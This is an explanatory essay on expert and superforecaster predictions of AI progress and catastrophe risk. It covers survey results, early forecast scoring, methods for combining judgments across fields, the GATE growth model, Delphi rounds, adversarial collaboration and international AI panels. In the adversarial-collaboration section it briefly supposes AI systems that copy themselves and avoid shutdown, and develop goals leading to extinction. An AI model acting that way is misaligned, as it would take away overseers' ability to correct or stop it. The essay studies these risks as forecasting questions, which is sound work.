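| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid AI progress, the median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15 percent. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that case, compared with about 30 percent if progress was slow. Optimists and pessimists both reasoned that faster progress leaves governments less time to adapt.

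Superforecasters were less worried than the experts in the 2022 persuasion tournament, but they were slightly more worried than the experts about the panel's smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The public gave this a 35 percent chance, about half of what either group gave. Whether superforecasters look complacent about AI therefore depends partly on how large a disaster they are asked about.

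### Early scores

A few of the panel's forecasts can already be scored. In 2025 the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2030. The middle half of the experts gave 10 to 50 percent. AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, although the panel's rules also require a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The median forecast has a Brier score of 1.28, where lower is better, compared with 1.62 for a forecast of 10 percent and 0.5 for 50 percent.

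One surprise cannot show that 20 percent was unreasonable, but other forecasts from the panel were also low. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest 80 percent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. Naam's conversion from other benchmarks suggests that agents reached eight hours within months. The experts' two forecasts are also hard to reconcile, because they have the horizon more than doubling in eight months and then taking more than three years to double slightly more than once.

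Investment has also grown faster than forecast. Murphy and colleagues report a median forecast of $260 billion for worldwide private investment in AI in 2030, up from $130 billion in 2024. According to the Stanford AI Index, American investment alone exceeded $260 billion in 2025. If the two sources count similar deals, investment passed the 2030 forecast about five years early.

These early scores probably make the panel look more cautious than it was. A forecast for 2030 can be scored in 2026 only if the actual figure has already passed it, while forecasts that prove too high can't be scored for years. The scores also give little reason to trust one field over another, because the fields made such similar forecasts.

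### Who answered, and what they were asked

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take the growth survey. Only 147 (3 percent) completed it, and 121 of those met the researchers' criteria. Experts willing to spend a working day on a survey may be unusual in other ways. The economists who replied were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of especially prominent economists. Adjusting for experience and location changed the results little, but such adjustments can't correct for opinions that made people more or less willing to reply.

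The panel had a somewhat higher participation rate, about 7 percent of the roughly 4,000 people on its recruitment lists. About 28 percent of respondents had ties to effective altruism, twice the share among those invited. Giving respondents with these ties less weight did not meaningfully change the overall results.

More importantly, neither project recruited historians, philosophers, biologists, roboticists or scholars of international relations as separate groups. The academics they did recruit mostly study AI, economic growth or new technology. An economist who publishes on AI has probably read computer scientists' results and discussed them with colleagues, so she may have interactional expertise in their field. Agreement among such people does not show that a typical economist agrees with a typical computer scientist.

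Shared information can also produce agreement. Respondents saw the same historical charts before answering, and Karger and colleagues suggest that some relied on them too heavily. On the Millennium Prize question, experts who gave high forecasts most often cited the remark by Demis Hassabis that also influenced Mayland. When experts in several fields rely on the same remark, their agreement adds little evidence.

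The panel's first question about the three scenarios asked what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for reality. The first version of the paper reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid, and would answer 20 percent while believing the chance was zero. The Institute changed its description of the results in December 2025. The objection does not apply to the growth survey, which asked for probabilities.

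Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress and that respondents could not choose anything slower. By the end of 2026, the programming abilities it described looked modest, while the household robots it described were still mostly demonstrations. Both projects bundled abilities like these into single scenarios, so people who chose the same scenario may have had different machines in mind.

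### Field or worldview?

If an expert's field predicts so little about her forecasts, something else must explain why experts differ so much. About half of the variation in the panel's answers came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered medicines to make up at least half of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected a tenth or less.

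Their written reasons suggest that general beliefs about technological change matter. One expert saw nothing in the period since ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress, while another called the progress over the same period "qualitatively immense". In the growth survey, economists relied mostly on past growth rates, slow adoption and how institutions respond to new technology, whichever scenario they were considering. This fits Fisher and Severini's view that disputes about AI are partly disputes about how history works.

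The evidence for this explanation is still indirect, because neither project has published a measure of such beliefs. The closest substitute is the panel's record of ties to effective altruism. Giving people with those ties less weight barely changed the results, but this is a weak test. Medians move little when a minority counts for less, and most of the questions were not about extinction, where the movement's views are most distinctive.

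The groups may differ more in their values than in their predictions. The public's growth forecasts were close to the economists', but 57 percent of the public and 14 percent of economists supported a government job guarantee. Researchers could better test the worldview explanation by asking people how long electricity and computers took to change the economy before asking them about AI. They could then check whether the answers about past technologies predict people's AI forecasts better than their field does.

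## Ways of combining judgments from different fields

Experts in the same field disagree so much about AI that a government can't get a reliable forecast just by picking the right field to consult. It has to combine conflicting answers, and the method it uses to combine them can change the result more than its choice of experts.

### Averaging probabilities

Suppose three experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20, 1 and 0.1 percent. The arithmetic mean adds the three figures and divides by three. The median is the middle one. The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), then multiplies the odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability:

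(0.25 × 0.0101 × 0.0010)^(1/3) = 0.0136, or 1.3%

| Method | Result | If the lowest estimate falls to 0.0001% | If the highest rises to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.0% | 7.0% | 13.7% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 0.14% | 1.9% |

The arithmetic mean is the correct way to combine three experts' estimates of a danger if only one of them understands it and each is equally likely to be that one. The mean can never fall below a third of the highest estimate, so one alarmed expert can keep the result high.

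The median works well when some answers may be careless or exaggerated. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the median forecast was also much more accurate than a typical participant's. But the median doesn't reflect how worried a minority is. It would still be 1 percent if the most worried expert raised their estimate from 20 to 90 percent.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have seen much the same evidence but interpret it differently. It also handles new evidence consistently, so if evidence doubles all three experts' odds, the combined odds double too. With the arithmetic mean, averaging the experts' new probabilities gives 11.8 percent, but doubling the odds of their old 7.0 percent average gives 13.1 percent. But the geometric mean is sensitive to tiny probabilities. For Tarsney's and Thorstad's estimates of the risk from power-seeking AI, 3.5 and 0.00002 percent, the arithmetic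 mean is 1.75 percent and the geometric mean of odds is 0.0085 percent, about 200 times lower.

All three methods can be too cautious when experts have different evidence, as people from different fields often do. Suppose a computer scientist and an economist both start at 50 percent, and each finds independent evidence that raises her estimate to 70 percent. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would estimate 84 percent (odds of (7/3)²), but every kind of average gives 70. The Good Judgment Project corrected for this by moving its combined forecasts further from 50 percent. This correction is risky for forecasts about AI, because experts in different fields often rely on the same charts and remarks by company executives.

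### Weighting experts by their accuracy

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to combine experts' judgments that gives better judges more influence. Analysts have used it for risks such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents. Each expert first answers test questions, usually at least ten, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, she gives three values that she thinks the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of falling below. These values create four ranges, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers.

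Cooke's calibration score measures how closely her results match those percentages. If sᵢ is the share of true values in each range, pᵢ is the share that should be there and N is the number of questions, the mismatch is

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst multiplies it by a measure of informativeness, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrow. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

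Suppose Eva and Finn each answer 20 questions. Eva's ranges contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values, exactly the expected numbers, so her calibration score is 1. Finn's contain 3, 7, 7 and 3, so his is about 0.10. Even if Finn's answers are twice as informative as Eva's, his weight is 0.2 to her 1, so she gets five-sixths of the total weight.

The method needs test questions that resemble the real one. Volcanologists can be tested on measurements from past eruptions, but there have been no past transitions to AGI. Sarma and colleagues say that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration. The choice of questions could also determine which field's experts score best, since questions about benchmark scores would probably favour computer scientists and questions about productivity would favour economists. In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on short-term questions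 had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so weighting participants by accuracy would not have settled their main disagreement. The pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' forecasts with their accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions, which can reveal overconfidence but can't show who understands AI.

### Dividing the question between fields

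Another approach is to let each field answer only the part of a question it knows about. Suppose computer scientists give a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2035. Economists give a 50 percent chance that, if it can, firms will quickly hand most of that work over to AI. Security scholars give a 10 percent chance that a catastrophe will follow if both happen. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3 percent.

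This is correct only if the later answers take account of everything the earlier events imply. Suppose the world is equally likely to be in an AI race, with governments and companies rushing, or to be cautious. Nobody yet knows which. The table shows the true probabilities in each case:

| | Race | Caution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most office work | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Firms quickly hand it over, if so | 80% | 20% | 50% |
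| Catastrophe, if both happen | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| All three | 13.0% | 0.1% | 6.5% |

The true risk is 6.5 percent, more than twice the product of the three averages. AI able to do office work by 2035 would probably mean the world was racing, so the economists should have answered 65 percent instead of 50. By the same reasoning, the security scholars should have answered 17 percent instead of 10. Dependence can also make the true risk lower than the product. If the 18 and 2 percent were swapped, so that catastrophe was less likely with a race than without one, the true risk would be 1.3 percent.

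Forecasters could avoid the error by estimating every combination of the hidden factors separately. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel, but Alexander points out that an AI system could work through them for a modest extra cost. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The product of the probabilities also covers only one route to catastrophe. It leaves out, for example, an attack on computer networks before most firms have adopted AI.

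Dividing a question can still help to locate a disagreement. In METR's pilot survey, specialists gave a median 20 percent chance of a threefold speed-up in AI progress, and superforecasters gave 8 percent. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians moved to 20.5 and 18 percent, so one test result would resolve most of the disagreement.

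The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. Participants estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The specialists' medians were all above 18 percent, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 percent. Assuming that AI progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, did not close the gap. This may be partly because the groups interpreted the threefold condition differently, even though it was carefully written. The specialists generally took it to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split.

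### Joining the fields in one model

A mathematical model can link the fields without asking each for a separate probability. *GATE* (2025), a technical paper from Epoch AI, does this by connecting computer scientists' scaling laws to an economic growth model. Its main equations, slightly simplified, form a loop:

1. **Research makes software more efficient.** The economists' research equation, applied to software, gives the growth rate of its efficiency S as g = θ × I^λ / S^φ. I is spending on research, θ is a constant, and λ and φ measure diminishing returns as before. Chips follow a similar equation, and the model slows both as they approach physical limits.
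2. **Efficiency and investment increase effective compute.** Effective compute, C, is computing power adjusted for better software. It changes by g × C − δ × C + q × H × S a year. The first term is the software gain, which applies to every chip already in use. The second is the loss as chips wear out or become obsolete, at a rate δ of about 30 percent a year. The third is new chips: spending q, times the computing power H that a dollar buys, times S.
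3. **Compute automates tasks.** The automated share of tasks is f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log₁₀(R/R₀)/Δ. R is the effective compute in the largest training run, with an allowance for letting the finished system compute longer on hard tasks. R₀ is the amount at which automation starts to rise above its present share, f₀. Full automation takes Δ further tenfold increases. With f₀ at 10 percent and Δ at 6, a run 1,000 times larger than R₀ automates 0.1 + 0.9 × 3/6 = 55 percent of tasks.
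4. **Tasks produce output.** Output is Y = A × W^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ. W combines the work of people and AI across all tasks, K is ordinary capital and F is anything in fixed supply, such as land. Part of Y then pays for more chips and research.

W includes the economists' bottlenecks, because too little work on tasks that still need people holds back the total. GATE's default setting for how easily tasks can replace one another corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which makes the bottlenecks much more severe.

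With its default settings, the model gives world growth of 23 percent in 2027. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) called that figure extremely unlikely, but took more seriously the finding that growth could exceed 20 percent a year once AI had automated only 30 percent of tasks. They then added three obstacles to the model: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers never find other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

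The model also gives $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, as the best level of AI investment for 2025. The largest announced project at the time was $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain the difference, but thought it was some evidence that the world was investing too little. The difference is at least as good evidence that the model leaves out something investors know about. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a shorter introduction to the model, advises against treating the results as precise predictions. One reason is that the model lets software replace manual workers without any robots.

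Reviewers from the two fields criticised different parts of the model. The economist Ben Golub praised its distinction between better software, which improves every existing computer, and better chips, which improve only new ones. His only real disagreement was with the idea that AI workers accumulate like capital. He thought that algorithms, software and equipment accumulate, while firms switch AI workers on and off as needed. He also thought the model had a significant limitation because it fixes how people and AI complement each other. An AI system that does routine work today makes an experienced employee more valuable, but a later one might supervise or replace her. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the model was far too conservative because in effect it ignored AI that works faster or better than any person. Its most aggressive preset scenario was much slower than his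 median forecast.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the GATE model on their podcast, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. They put the chance of world growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand. They noted that GATE uses a single elasticity for every pair of tasks, including trimming a hedge and pouring a latte, and that the model is too pessimistic in one respect, because AI in it never invents anything outside computing. With the slowest settings Benzell could choose, growth still reached 10 percent in 2030.

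Their most important criticism is that the third equation, which converts computing power into automated tasks, has an arbitrary shape. Computer scientists have evidence about how computing power affects test scores, and economists have evidence about how automation affects output, but neither field has measured the link between test scores and automation. The model therefore combines two well-studied subjects, but its results depend heavily on the poorly studied link between them. Fradkin still valued the model as a way for technologists and economists to see each other's assumptions.

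### Delphi rounds

Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed the Delphi method at RAND in the early 1950s. Experts answer a question separately and anonymously. An organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds. Anonymity keeps a famous or forceful participant from dominating.

In an early trial of the Delphi method, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. Four were economists, and the others were a systems analyst, an electronics engineer and a specialist in how buildings withstand attack. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After five rounds, the range was 167 to 360. Nobody could check these estimates against the true number, and people may move towards the middle because they dislike standing out. Agreement after a Delphi exercise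 is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who never saw one another's answers.

Delphi can also help experts choose what to ask. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used it in *Forecasting AI Progress* to decide which questions and methods researchers should prioritise, and the experts recommended a wide variety of methods. This use carries less risk of false agreement, because a long list can include a question that only one field thought of.

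### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. According to the Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published in 2024, all the worried participants were specialists, recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

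For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would most change their estimates of the danger. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The debate didn't cause all of this small change, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention politicians and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the estimates moved so little.

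One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Simple arithmetic shows why decisive cruxes are rare. Suppose a worried participant gives catastrophe a 25 percent chance, a sceptic gives it 1 percent, and both think some event has a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. The figures below come from the Institute's own examples, applied here to a single event:

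| | Worried participant | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If the event happens | 6.2% | 3.4% | 2.8 points |
| If it does not | 29.7% | 0.4% | 29.3 points |

The event would nearly end the disagreement, but it probably won't happen, and if it doesn't, the two will move further apart. The expected gap is still 24 points (0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3). Two people can expect an event to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely it is, which helps explain why camps that expect the same near future rarely find a test that will settle their dispute.

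The project was more successful at locating the disagreement. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas by 2100, so they did not disagree about whether advanced AI was coming. They disagreed about four other things:

- how long it would take AI to go far beyond human abilities in every area
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
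- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced system
- how well society would respond

Much of the dispute between the worried participants and the sceptics was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the two groups gave similar chances, 40 percent and 30 percent respectively, of a severe outcome such as extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being.

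The sceptics and the worried group also differed in their general outlooks. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that disappeared after humans arrived. The worried group gave more weight to arguments with many theoretical steps, whereas sceptics wanted demonstrations. But some sceptics thought that even a 1 percent risk was far too high, so the groups might have agreed more about policy than about probabilities.

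A shift this small is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent reported some change of belief, 24 percent reported none and 41 percent said it was complicated. Few abandoned their original theory, but many came to see more clearly when each side's theory held.

Analysing arguments that people have already made may reveal many of the same points with less work. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what prominent optimists and pessimists argued on Lex Fridman's podcast, and similarly concluded that people disagree about AI risk mainly because their ideas about causes and their forecasts differ, and only secondarily because their moral values do. The joint statement by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams likewise clarified a dispute without ending it. Sarma and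 colleagues consider such clarification useful because a government needs to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. More testing may settle a dispute about facts, but not one about values.

### International scientific panels

Governments often ask a scientific panel to assess what a body of research implies. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations created in 1988. Its authors review published work and state their certainty in fixed terms, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66 percent. Representatives of its 195 member governments then approve the summary line by line. This makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, but also lets governments influence the wording.

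The International AI Safety Report began after a summit of 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations can comment on the text, but the independent writers decide what it contains. Most of the senior advisers to the first edition, in 2025, were computer scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan. The others included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson.

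The writers describe competing views instead of combining them into one estimate, so these people don't need to agree. The 2026 edition explains that economists disagree about how far AI will reduce employment and wages, and that experts differ widely on the chance of losing control of AI. It recommends no policies. This is an honest way to report a divided field, but readers have to decide how much weight each view deserves.

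The United Nations has a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They include Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, and their fields range from machine learning to public health and child development. The panel must summarise existing research every year without prescribing policy, and its first summary is due for a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

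The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, arguing that the panel went beyond the UN's role. Its opposition matters more than it would for many scientific subjects, because most of the leading AI developers are American and the developers hold much of the evidence about their most advanced systems. Climate scientists, by contrast, can check one another's temperature records.

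The other main difference from climate science is that AI changes faster. The IPCC's sixth round of assessments took eight years, from 2015 to 2023. An AI assessment of that length finishing now would have started before OpenAI released GPT-2. Both AI panels therefore report every year, but even that can be too slow. For example, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem seven months after the 2026 safety report appeared.

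### Who is missing, and whether mixing fields helps

Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasting relies on too few disciplines and want it to include more historians of technology, cognitive scientists, econometricians and researchers who study complex systems. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) also finds that predictions by experts from a single discipline have tended to fare poorly, partly because each expert sees only part of the subject. But he warns that a group can become too broad to manage. He considers role-playing exercises, in which participants act as governments or companies, among the most promising methods. These exercises can show how one field's assumptions affect another's, for example when a player representing a government reacts to a new AI system in a way the system's developers did not expect. They can show possible outcomes but don't estimate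 how likely those outcomes are.

There is little direct evidence that mixed groups make better forecasts about AI, but there is a clear reason why they might. If n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, with variance v, and the correlation between any two errors is r, the variance of their average's error is

v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Suppose each person's error has variance v, and errors within one field have a correlation of 0.8 because its members use the same data and models. Averaging ten of their judgments reduces the variance only to 0.82v. Averaging the judgments of two people from different fields whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces it to 0.6v, so those two would do better than the ten.

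The benefit of combining judgments from different fields depends on the fields making different mistakes. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, economists and computer scientists gave such similar forecasts that combining the two groups would probably have changed the average little. Experts whom such surveys have not recruited as separate groups, such as roboticists and historians of technology, are the most likely to add something. A survey could test this by asking them the same short-term questions and checking whether their errors differ from those of the experts already on the panel.
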